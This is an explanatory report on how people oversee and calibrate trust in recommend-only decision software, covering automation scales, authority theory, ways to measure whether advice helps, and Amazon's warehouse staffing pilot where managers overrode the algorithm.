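# Human oversight and trust in AI systems that recommend but do not act

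## What a recommend-only system does and who decides

A recommend-only system is software that proposes an action but cannot carry it out; a person must do so. Such systems suggest doses to doctors, routes to dispatchers and order quantities to buyers. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and decides whether to act on it. Research on how operators use this advice began with autopilots and industrial controllers, decades before language models, and most of its vocabulary dates from that period.

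For example, a warehouse staffing tool might forecast that more parcels will reach the sorting area over the next two hours than the people there can handle. It proposes moving three people from packing to sorting. The proposal appears on the shift manager's screen, and the tool takes no further action. If she agrees, she picks three people from packing and sends them across. If she does something else, such as moving one person or nobody, she overrides the proposal.

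### Four steps, each open to automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide work like this into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each step to a different degree. The warehouse tool does nearly all of the gathering (order counts, scanner readings, the roster), all of the analysis (forecasting) and most of the choosing, but none of the carrying out.

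The division is useful when a recommendation turns out to be bad, because a fault in any of the first three steps can produce the same message on the manager's screen, "move three people." A dead scanner may have left a pallet out of the count. The count may be complete but the forecast wrong, perhaps because last week's promotion has ended. Or the forecast may be sound but the choice poor, because the tool has no record of who knows how to sort.

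Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, regards the four steps as a coarse grouping of a hierarchy of tasks, and adds two things that an auditor should record. The first is how broad a task the software handles, which may range from proposing a single move to proposing the whole evening's staffing plan. The second is how many people, machines or dollars the decision commits. Two tools that only give advice may still differ enormously in how much harm a bad suggestion can do.

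### Where a recommend-only system sits on the scale of automation

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people on the surface could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer. The paraphrase below follows the general form that Parasuraman and colleagues gave the scale in 2000, with the warehouse added.

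| Level | What the computer does | What it would mean in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The manager plans the shift unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options | She sees every possible move |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | She sees the two or three best moves |
| **4** | **Proposes one** | **She sees "move three people" and must move them herself** |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal if a person approves | She presses "accept" and the software reassigns the three |
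| 6 | Allows a set time for a veto, then acts | The reassignment goes out in five minutes unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | She learns of the move afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | She learns of it if she looks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | She may never learn of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | She has no part in it |

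Recommend-only systems occupy levels 2 to 4. The warehouse tool is at level 4 because it recommends a single move. Level 4 is easy to confuse with level 5, where the machine carries out the plan once a person approves it. Miller marks the boundary by separating "recommend" authority from "approval" authority. His "recommend" category is slightly wider than the definition used for the warehouse tool because it lets the person hand execution back to the machine, which a recommend-only system does not allow.

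A screen with an "accept" button could belong to either level, and pressing the button shows which. If three people's handheld scanners then direct them to sorting without the manager doing anything more, the system has authority to act, conditional on approval, whatever the product sheet calls it. At level 5 the manager can approve the move from her desk, but at level 4 she has to go to packing to carry it out, and there she may notice that the line is already two people short.

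*Ensuring human control over AI infused systems*, an essay published by the US National Academies, argues that the levels-of-automation scale treats control as zero-sum, so that any control the machine gains, the person must lose. Drivers who can choose whether to use automated parking gain automation without losing control. The objection also applies to the warehouse. A better forecast doesn't reduce the manager's control, and a tool that let her correct the roster before it made the forecast would give her more control than she had with a clipboard.

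A higher level of autonomy is not necessarily better. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) used agents built on language models to simulate the beer distribution game, in which each firm in a supply chain orders stock from the next. A firm's costs were only weakly linked to how autonomously its agent worked. Firms far from the customer did better with more autonomy, while firms close to the customer did worse. A simulated game can't establish what would happen in a real warehouse, but these results don't support the idea that a system that recommends is just a less mature version of one that acts.

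### Formal authority and real authority

The scale records what the software is allowed to do, but not who determines the outcome. A manager who has the right to refuse recommendations may in practice accept all of them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. They were writing about companies, where a board approves what the executives bring to it and the executives approve what the divisions bring to them.

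Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. Some of the projects are harmful enough that neither would pick one blind. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e; each can raise the probability by spending more effort. An informed superior takes her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. She accepts the proposal, because it beats doing nothing and a choice of her own might be worse. Her expected payoff is

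EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort.

The second term, (1 − E)e, is the probability that the subordinate has real authority, meaning that his proposal settles the matter although the superior could have overruled him. In the shift manager's case, she is the superior and the tool is the subordinate. If she looks into one recommendation in ten for herself, and the tool has the data for a well-founded proposal nine times in ten, then the tool's proposal is decisive in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases, even though the tool has no permission to move anybody.

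The model also explains why checking tends to fade. The superior's gain from a little more investigation is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.9, that comes to 55% of B if the subordinate is informed half the time, and 19% if he is informed nine times in ten. The superior therefore gains less from checking a better adviser. On this account, a manager who stops checking a good tool is responding sensibly to its record, so the problem is hard to fix by telling her to be more attentive.

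Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload and urgency. A superior with too many decisions under her formal authority has little time to learn about any of them, so she endorses proposals that she would have rejected had she known more. They also observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept a document if they wait until it is finished to get involved. A shift manager who first thinks about staffing when the recommendation appears is in much the same position.

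Not all of this theory applies to software. In a company, a superior may do well to hold back, because a subordinate whom she constantly overrules stops making the effort to investigate. Overruling a forecasting program has no such effect. The program also has no career to advance, but α can still be less than 1 because its designers may have set it to maximise parcels per hour, while the manager is also responsible for rest breaks and injuries.

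The idea is also hard to apply because a record of acceptances doesn't show who holds the real authority. If the manager accepts every recommendation, the tool may hold all of it, or she may have examined each proposal and agreed. The two cases differ in what she would have done with a bad recommendation, so an auditor has to check how she handled bad ones. Without that evidence, her signature on each decision proves only that she kept formal authority.

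An uninformed superior still has some power. In a variant of the model, one of the projects would cause her a loss, and she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her verifiable evidence that rules that project out. The warehouse equivalent would be a rule that no proposal goes ahead unless the screen shows how many people it leaves in packing. The manager can enforce this rule without redoing the forecast.

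When the adviser is a language model, its behaviour depends partly on the vendor that trained it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to commercial models that support business decisions, and argues that a system that sets the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep formal sign-off. A business can rewrite its prompts but cannot undo the vendor's training. Park tested the effect of such training with 20 two-option business scenarios, comparing an open model (Meta's Llama) before and after it. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it legitimate reason to, and commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. The claim about real authority is plausible, but these experiments do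 not test it, because they measured what the models recommended and not whether managers followed the recommendations.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Whether managers do go along with the system's recommendations is often discussed as a question of trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation that predates language models, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The "agent" may be a person or a machine. The definition includes vulnerability because trust matters only where the person stands to lose something, as a manager does if the tool is wrong and the packing line backs up.

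Reliance is what the person does. Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and other things can interfere along the way. An operator may trust a system but have no time to use it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. The manager may believe the forecast and still leave the three packers where they are because a lorry is waiting. A colleague who has a low opinion of the tool may follow it all evening because her boss reviews her overrides.

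For this reason, a survey of attitudes is a poor substitute for a record of decisions. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, in which people completed a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high for complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This single result on an old kind of system does not show that trusting people are generally more vigilant, but it does show that people can behave in the opposite way to what their attitude scores suggest.

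Lee and See argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is for the decision at hand. This is demanding because reliability can vary from one decision to the next. A tool may forecast ordinary weekdays well but the day after a public holiday badly. A manager who holds one general opinion of it will trust it too little on ordinary weekdays and too much after a holiday.

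### Four outcomes of a recommendation

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. The possibilities for a single recommendation fit in a two-by-two table.

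| | The manager follows it | The manager rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: sorting needed three more people and got them | Under-reliance: sorting needed them and parcels pile up |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: three people stand idle in sorting while packing falls behind | Appropriate reliance: she knew that the expected lorry had broken down and kept them in packing |

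Automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output instead of checking for oneself, is one cause of the outcome in the lower left cell. The outcome in the lower right cell often depends on local knowledge, meaning facts the operator can observe but the system cannot. The table is a simplification. The manager might move two people instead of three, for example, and Lee and See caution that reliance is often a matter of degree.

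Many organisations track only adherence, the share of recommendations that operators carry out as given. That figure adds up the left-hand column and ignores the rows. Suppose a tool issues 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Adherence | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A follows everything | 80 | 0 | 100% | 80 |
| Manager B rejects one in five at random | 64 | 4 | 80% | 68 |
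| Manager C rejects only the wrong ones | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100 |

B and C have the same adherence but very different results, and B does worse than A, who accepts every recommendation. Overrides therefore don't prove that human oversight is working. They help only if they fall on wrong recommendations more often than they would by chance. The figure to watch is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that human review rejects, which is zero for A, 20% for B and 100% for C.

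Those responsible for a recommend-only system have to start with the records of individual recommendations, because they can't tell whether a manager is over-reliant without knowing which recommendations were wrong. They can then examine why people override the system. Some overrides reflect local knowledge or goals that the software lacks, while others come from distrust or a wish to stay in control. The time available for a decision affects them all. Those reasons help determine what the system should recommend, how it should present its advice and how it should respond when an operator refuses. They should decide whether to let the system act by itself only after that work, one stage at a time, with regular checks that reviewers still catch its mistakes.

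## Measuring whether the recommendations are good

The comparison of managers A, B and C assumed that somebody knew which 20 of the 100 recommendations were wrong. In a working warehouse, nobody knows this at the start. If the shift manager refuses to move three packers to sorting, the records show how the evening went with them in packing, but there is no direct evidence of how it would have gone if they had moved. Accepted recommendations have a similar problem, because nobody sees whether sorting would have coped without the extra people.

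An analyst can still check part of the advice. If the tool forecasts how many orders customers will place in the next two hours, the analyst can compare the forecast with the actual number whatever the manager did, since customers don't know how she has staffed the floor. A forecast of parcels reaching sorting is harder to score, because every packer who moves to sorting stops packing, so fewer parcels arrive there. Even if a forecast is perfect, moving three people may not have been the best response to it.

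Comparing the evenings when managers followed the tool with the evenings when they refused won't show whether its advice is good, because managers don't refuse at random. Suppose they refuse mainly when packing is already short of people. Those evenings would go badly under any plan, so output will look better when managers follow the tool, even if its advice is worthless. If they follow it only when they are overwhelmed, good advice will look harmful. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied college advisers who worked with a statistical early-warning system. They similarly proved that records of what advisers did and how students fared cannot by themselves show that the advisers used their extra knowledge to choose interventions that helped.

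### An operator who never finds out

Missing outcomes can also keep an operator from learning how good an AI system's recommendations are. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, show this with a mathematical model in which a physician decides, patient after patient, whether to perform a biopsy. She forms her own opinion, sees the machine's recommendation, and performs the biopsy if the probability of disease, given both, is high enough. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, so she updates her belief about it by Bayes' rule after each biopsy result. The model assumes that she learns nothing about the machine from patients she sends home without a biopsy, a limitation De Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias.

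For example, suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and the physician performs a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is at least 10%. She judges 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones correctly. A better machine would judge 90% of each group correctly, and a worse one 70%. The machine is in fact the better type, and for now she trusts it enough to follow its recommendations.

Out of 100 patients, the machine correctly flags 9 of the 10 who are sick and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 who are healthy. The physician sees nine hits and nine false alarms. Each hit multiplies her odds that the machine is the better type by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third. The false alarms outweigh the hits, so her confidence falls. The machine also correctly cleared 81 healthy patients, which would raise her confidence if she verified them, but she never does.

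In general, while she follows the machine, the logarithm of her odds changes on average, per patient, by

p × a × ln(a₁/a₂) + (1 − p) × f × ln(f₁/f₂).

Here p is the share of patients who are sick, a is the share of sick patients that the actual machine flags, and f is the share of healthy patients that it flags. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the better and the worse type. With the numbers above, a better machine loses ground whenever p is below about 33%.

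As her confidence falls, the physician goes back to her own judgement. She now performs biopsies on the patients she herself suspects, including some whom the machine would have cleared, so she sees results for both kinds of advice. If the machine is better than she is, these results restore her confidence until she follows it again, and then her confidence starts to fall. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle continues forever, so she never settles on either ignoring the machine or always following it. They also show that if more than about 65% of patients have the disease, and the physician wants to be surer before she acts, there is some chance that she will permanently trust a machine that is worse than she is.

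ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan teach, concludes that systematic overriding doesn't necessarily come from algorithm aversion. A physician who keeps overruling a better machine may be responding sensibly to the only results she sees.

The physician overlooks one clue, how often the machine advises against a biopsy. In the example, the better machine clears 82 patients in 100 and the worse one would clear 66. An auditor with a full log could use that difference if he knew how common the disease was and how each type of machine performs. The warehouse manager also gets more feedback than the physician, because if she refuses to move anyone, she can still see whether sorting backs up.

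### Does measurement require enforcement?

Some planners at Amazon held that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without controls that make managers carry out the staffing moves it recommends, according to internal documents that Business Insider obtained in 2026. El HuffPost's *'Apágalo ahora y te lo explico'* and IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) relay the claim. Amazon replied that it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that some of the reported material came from an early planning document.

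The company had tried something close to enforcement before. According to BloombergQuint, executives told managers at one warehouse in spring 2019 to rely on AutoFlow, a program that issued new staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but were mostly supposed to leave it alone. The head of the shipping department recalled the early message as "let the train run into the wall". At first the software overreacted to modest changes in demand, and following its advice exposed that fault but hurt the work shifts involved.

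The planners are right that somebody has to carry out some refused recommendations to find out how they would have turned out, but managers don't have to carry out all of them. A lottery could select one in twenty low-risk refusals, and the manager would be asked to make the recommended move after all, with a right to stop if it proves unsafe. The results could be used to estimate how the other low-risk recommendations would have turned out.

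Enforcing every recommendation also removes the comparison needed to measure whether the recommendations are good. If managers must follow them every evening, the records contain no evenings run on the managers' own plans, and a good month may just have been a quiet one. In De Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a physician who always obeys the machine can become certain of the wrong conclusion about it. An analyst who used the full log could avoid her mistake, but he would still not know how managers would have done on their own.

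### Silent running, lotteries and time blocks

The least disruptive test is to run the tool silently, storing its recommendations without showing them to managers. A few weeks of this will reveal broken data feeds, poor forecasts and absurd proposals. AutoFlow's early versions recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another, a fault that a silent log would show without disrupting a shift. The log also shows how often the tool would have recommended what managers did anyway. If they already make the same choice 95% of the time, its recommendations can improve only the remaining 5% of decisions. A silent test can't show the results of recommended moves that nobody made or how managers would respond to the advice.

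Randomly choosing which recommendations to display fills part of that gap. The software shows or withholds each recommendation at random, and logs the withheld ones too. The analyst compares average output for all the recommendations shown, including those the managers refused, with average output for all those withheld. Leaving out the refused ones would bring back the bias of the shortcut, because managers chose which to refuse.

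The difference measures the value of offering these managers the advice in this form. A difference of zero doesn't prove that the advice is bad, because the tool may have good advice and deliver it unhelpfully, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*.

The advisers in the study by Schechtman and colleagues worked at Georgia State University, one of eleven institutions in a randomised trial that began in 2016. The university assigned 520 students to intensive advising, which combined the early-warning system with regular reviews of degree plans and specially trained advisers, and 517 to ordinary advising. After six years the intensive group's graduation rate was 7% higher. This is good evidence that the package helped at Georgia State, but because the trial tested the whole package, it doesn't show how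 much the alerts contributed and how much the advisers did. None of the other ten institutions found a significant benefit, so a company that tests a tool in one building should be cautious about expecting the same result in another.

When a warehouse tool recommends moving workers between areas, comparing those areas can count harm to one as a benefit of the advice. Suppose sorting and packing each handle 1,000 parcels an hour, and the lottery assigns sorting to have its advice shown and packing to have its advice withheld. Three packers move to sorting, which works through its backlog at 1,090 an hour, while packing drops to 940. The comparison shows a benefit of 150 parcels an hour, but 60 of those parcels are packing's loss. Once the backlog is gone, the building can ship only the 940 parcels an hour that packing completes.

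A better plan is to show the advice to every manager in the building during some blocks of time, such as shifts, and to none of them during others, then compare how many parcels leave on time. Strictly alternating the blocks can match the weekly schedule, so that the advice is always on when the big deliveries arrive. The tester can avoid this by pairing similar shifts, such as two Tuesday evenings, and tossing a coin to decide which one gets the advice.

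Blocks also have drawbacks. A backlog from one shift carries over to the next, so the analyst may need to discard the first hour of each block or leave a gap between blocks. Four weeks of two shifts a day yield only 56 blocks, even if the tool made thousands of recommendations. With so few blocks, chance can hide a small benefit or create the appearance of one.

### From a 3% average to a 5% effect

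Suppose the tool makes one staffing proposal per shift and a lottery decides whether managers see it. When they see it, they follow it 60% of the time. Output averages 3% more on the shifts with the proposal shown than on the shifts with it hidden. That average mixes followed and refused advice. If refused advice changes nothing, the followed advice must account for the whole gain:

3% = 0.6 × (effect where followed) + 0.4 × 0, so the effect where followed is 3 / 0.6 = 5%.

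The division depends on several assumptions. The lottery alone must decide when the display is on, so nobody may switch it on for an evening that looks difficult. One shift's draw must also not affect another shift's output, as it could if a backlog carries over or if one manager takes extra sorters from another's team.

The 5% estimate also assumes that showing the advice affects output only when managers follow it. If a manager refuses to move three people but raises output by postponing a break because of the forecast, some of the 3% came from "refused" advice and 5% is too high. Wang and Baiocchi's framework handles this better because it requires only that the display affect output through whatever the manager decides, but the analyst then has to record the full decision, not just whether the manager followed the advice.

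The simple division also assumes that managers never make the proposed move when the advice is hidden. If they make it unprompted on 20% of those shifts, displaying the advice raises the rate from 20% to 60%, so the divisor is 0.4 and the effect is 7.5%. This version assumes in addition that seeing a move recommended never leads a manager to refuse it when she would otherwise have made it.

Division also increases the uncertainty. If the trial's estimate of the average gain ranges from 1% to 5%, the estimated effect of followed advice ranges from about 1.7% to 8.3%.

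Most importantly for anyone considering enforcement, the 5% applies only to advice that managers chose to follow. If the refused 40% would also have raised output by 5%, full adherence would yield 5% overall. If the managers had good reasons to refuse, and the refused moves would have cut output by 10%, full adherence would yield 0.6 × 5% − 0.4 × 10% = −1%. The trial's results fit both cases equally well.

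### When the effect changes with use

A manager may use the tool differently in her third month than on her first evening. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose estimating four effects. The percentages in the table are invented for the warehouse example.

| Effect | What the comparison is, on a given evening | Example |
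|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Managers who see the advice for the first time, against managers who have never had it | +4% |
| Habituation | Managers who have had it all along, against managers who see it for the first time | −3% |
| Global | Managers who have had it all along, against managers who have never had it | +1% |
| Skilling | Managers who have just lost it, against managers who have never had it | −2% |

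The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-evening trial would measure a 4% gain that mostly disappears with use. The skilling effect matters when the system goes down. In this example, managers who have come to rely on the tool do worse without it than if they had never had it.

These changes undermine a trial that randomly shows the same manager advice on some evenings and withholds it on others. If the recommendations teach her that sorting backs up at seven o'clock, she will plan better on evenings without advice too, and the trial will understate how much the tool helped her. If she stops watching the queues because she expects a warning, she will do worse on evenings without advice, and the tool will look better than it is. Wang and Baiocchi calculate that randomising by decision gives biased results when automation bias grows, when fatigue with alerts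 grows, and even when people gradually learn to rely on the tool appropriately.

Their alternative randomly assigns some managers to always have the advice, some to never have it, and others to gain or lose it at staggered dates. An analyst can then estimate all four effects without this bias, but the estimates are noisier, and a site with six managers has too few people to fill the groups. A company with many sites could stagger the dates by building, which would also keep managers who share staff in the same group.

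The framework assumes that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial and recommends a single action. Wang and Baiocchi say that many generative and large language models fall outside that scope, but argue that the same concepts apply. A company testing a language-model adviser should at least record the model version and treat a vendor's update as the start of a new trial.

### Person alone, system alone, both together

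Tests that show or withhold advice compare managers who have the tool with managers who don't. They don't measure how well the tool would do if managers carried out all its proposals. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the managers' review improves on the advice or makes it worse.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports results from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that shows why all three performances matter. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and classified pictures of birds, using the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for both tasks.

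| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In both tasks people did better with the AI than without it, so comparing only those two conditions would have made both look like successes. But people working with the AI scored four percentage points lower than the AI alone on the hotel reviews, while on the birds they did better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

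Their own study is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, it expresses all 370 as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

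| Experiments in which | Both together, against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| The person alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The AI alone beat the person alone | −0.54 |
| The task was to choose between set options | −0.27 |
| The task was to create something | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

A manager who receives a staffing recommendation has to choose between options, and in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after input from an algorithm. The findings are therefore directly relevant to recommend-only systems. They don't predict how any one system will perform, because results varied enormously between experiments and researchers may have picked tasks unlike those in ordinary workplaces. The meta-analysis also includes no studies published after mid-2023, so its averages are weak evidence about today's language-model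 advisers.

A person and a tool together can do worse than either would alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) prove in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that occasional departures from a plan with several steps can lead to arbitrarily poor results. In the warehouse, the tool might recommend moving three packers to sorting at six because its plan brings them back at eight. If the manager accepts the first move but refuses the second, packing misses the last lorry, which would not have happened under the tool's full plan or her own.

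With bird pictures, researchers can easily score the system alone because they know the right label for each one. In a warehouse, scoring it alone requires a third kind of time block, in which managers carry out every proposal that isn't unsafe. This is the best argument for using enforcement to measure the system, and it justifies enforcing proposals on a few randomly chosen shifts, with other shifts kept for comparison.

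The discouraging average may also be partly due to how researchers ran the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether each decision was right. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers.

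With that feedback, human-AI combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider where the AI explained its advice, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it. Because they reanalysed the same studies, their paper adds no evidence on newer systems.

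If feedback does turn out to matter, a manager who rejects a recommendation will struggle to benefit from it, because she can't see what would have happened if she had followed the advice. As the closest substitute, a company could show her the results of its lotteries and time blocks, broken down by the kinds of evening on which she tends to override recommendations.

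## When overrides come from local knowledge or different goals

In June and July 2026, Business Insider used internal documents and Slack messages to report on Amazon's tests of software that works out where each warehouse employee should be. According to the reports, managers kept refusing the software's advice, and Amazon attributed this largely to habit.

### Amazon's staffing pilot

The June report was about Full Facility Load Balancing, a program that recalculates staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed stations to busier ones. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a newsletter item on the report, the pilot focused on Container Build, where workers load packages into outbound carts. Amazon aimed to extend the program within the year to all its North American fulfilment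 centres that use robotics. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called those figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

Full Facility Load Balancing works alongside DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station, which automatically records when support staff check in. All three started out as aids for managers. According to IT之家, Business Insider had by July seen messages in which managers ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to switch off the automated controls, or found ways around them.

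The managers complained that the software recommended cutting staff after brief dips in volume, although the work could return within minutes, according to El HuffPost. They also said it pulled people out of urgent areas and stopped managers from reassigning idle workers, and that employees could not take on new tasks while the separate systems synchronised. One manager said the automated moves left packages circling the building instead of going through the first time, and wanted the system turned off until somebody fixed it. Another asked whether the system understood that Henry, who was 6 foot 3 and weighed 250 pounds, was much better at chasing packages than Henrietta, who was 67, under five feet tall and weighed less than 100 pounds.

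Soon after Amazon first tested a version of the software that enforced its recommendations at one or more sites, a manager asked for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend enforcement.

Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best models unless the system enforced limits. They had evidence that some sites overstaffed, exploited loopholes in the rules or hid hours by editing time records. The company planned to track each departure from the recommendations, according to newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek account of the July report, and it listed fewer manual interventions among its measures of success for 2026. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," according to one planning document quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon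 warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026).

Amazon rejected the premise of the July report. It said that the pilot was small, that managers still made the final decisions, and that the Slack channel included only a handful of managers and existed to collect criticism of the pilot. It also said that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent and that it was still adjusting the algorithms.

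The public record doesn't show whether the advice was good. Neither Amazon nor Business Insider has published a comparison between shifts that followed the recommendations and similar shifts that did not. The savings are projections, and the complaints come from a channel set up to gather them.

Amazon's history makes the complaint about overreaction plausible. In 2019 its earlier program, AutoFlow, sent workers to new stations and then sent them back a couple of hours later. BloombergQuint also reports that AutoFlow improved with time, so a manager who was right to refuse its advice in the first month might have been wrong to do so a year later.

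An operator may override a recommendation because she has information the system lacks, her goal differs from the one the system was built to serve, following the recommendation takes too much effort, or she will be blamed if it goes wrong. A single refusal looks the same in all four cases, but reviewers can often tell the reasons apart by comparing several hundred logged refusals.

### Facts the system lacks

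Simple arithmetic shows when the complaint about brief lulls would be justified. Suppose packing runs out of work for L minutes, and it takes t minutes to walk to sorting and log in there, and as long again to come back. A packer who stays put is idle throughout the lull. If he moves, he works in sorting for L − t minutes, then misses t minutes of packing on the way back, after the work has returned. The move therefore gains

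L − 2t

minutes of work, assuming that sorting can use him and that he is as fast there. If t is four minutes, moving him during a 20-minute lull gains 12 minutes, but moving him during a six-minute lull loses two. Software that rechecks staffing every three minutes can detect both lulls. To recommend well, it also has to predict how long each will last. The manager may have a better idea because she can see the next lorry backing up to the dock.

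When managers override the system because it lacks a fact, their overrides cluster around a particular circumstance. Managers on different shifts refuse the same kind of proposal under the same conditions and accept most others. If they refuse 60% of the proposals that follow a sudden dip in volume and 15% of the rest, the analyst knows to examine those dips. A habit that managers picked up from one another could produce the same pattern, so he should then check how long the dips lasted. The managers were right to wait if most dips ended within six minutes, but Amazon's explanation looks better if most lasted 20.

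The claim about Henry and Henrietta needs a different check because it could be an observation about their work or an assumption about age and size. The log can show how quickly each of them cleared stray packages when assigned to the job. If there is a real difference, the tool should use their training and their record at the task. Adding age and weight to the tool would build the assumption into every later recommendation.

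Local knowledge should matter most where the system has the least data, and one field experiment found this pattern. In 2020, Kesavan and Kushwaha reported on a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's demand forecasts. Merchants overrode its recommendations 71.24% of the time, and this reduced profitability by 5.77%, according to a summary by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. But overrides raised profitability for products in the growth stage of sales and lowered it for products in decline, probably because the tool had little sales history for the growing products, so the merchants' outside knowledge counted for more.

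A retailer that saw only the 5.77% loss might have banned overrides and lost the gains they brought on newer products. It would have done better to keep overrides for products with a short sales history and question them for the rest. In a warehouse, overrides might help in the same way during a promotion or after a new conveyor is installed, because the tool has no comparable evenings in its data.

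In a 2010 study of inventory management, Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that letting store managers depart from the system's orders may raise profits, because the managers have better information. The car-parts experiment was less favourable to discretion, but the two findings are compatible because the value of an override depends on what the operator knows about the particular item.

But operators don't always save their overrides for cases where the system is weak. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment on software that recommends when store managers should reorder and how much, found that managers departed from the algorithm most when it was most precise. They complied more when it was least precise, which is when their own discretion would have been most valuable. The study calls this a "compliance trap" and suggests that managers turn to the algorithm when demand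 is hard to forecast and rely on themselves when the task seems easy.

An auditor can quickly check whether overrides come from local knowledge by grouping past recommendations by how accurate the tool's forecasts usually are under similar conditions, then comparing override rates. If managers are overriding because they know facts the tool lacks, they should do so more often where its forecasts are poor. If they override more where the forecasts are accurate, local knowledge is probably not the main reason.

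### Goals the system does not share

Some of the Amazon managers wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect output there. Others believed the work required more people than the software recommended. Managers in both groups would refuse to release staff, but the first group had a different goal from the software, and the second disputed the facts behind its recommendation.

Suppose a packing manager's log for one month looks like this:

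| Proposal | Times proposed | Times refused |
|---|---|---|
| Send packers to sorting | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Take people from sorting | 50 | 5 (10%) |

The imbalance suggests that she is protecting packing, perhaps because her boss judges her only by its output, but the table would look the same if the tool regularly underestimated packing's workload. The analyst should compare the forecasts with what arrived. If the tool predicted 1,000 parcels an hour and packing received 1,100, she may have been correcting for the tool's error. If the forecasts were accurate, he should check whether her refusals raised packing's output while fewer parcels left the building on time.

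Job rotation offers another test. If she takes over sorting and begins to refuse proposals that would send sorters to packing, she favors whichever area she is responsible for. If she still thinks packing needs more people, she probably knows or believes something about packing.

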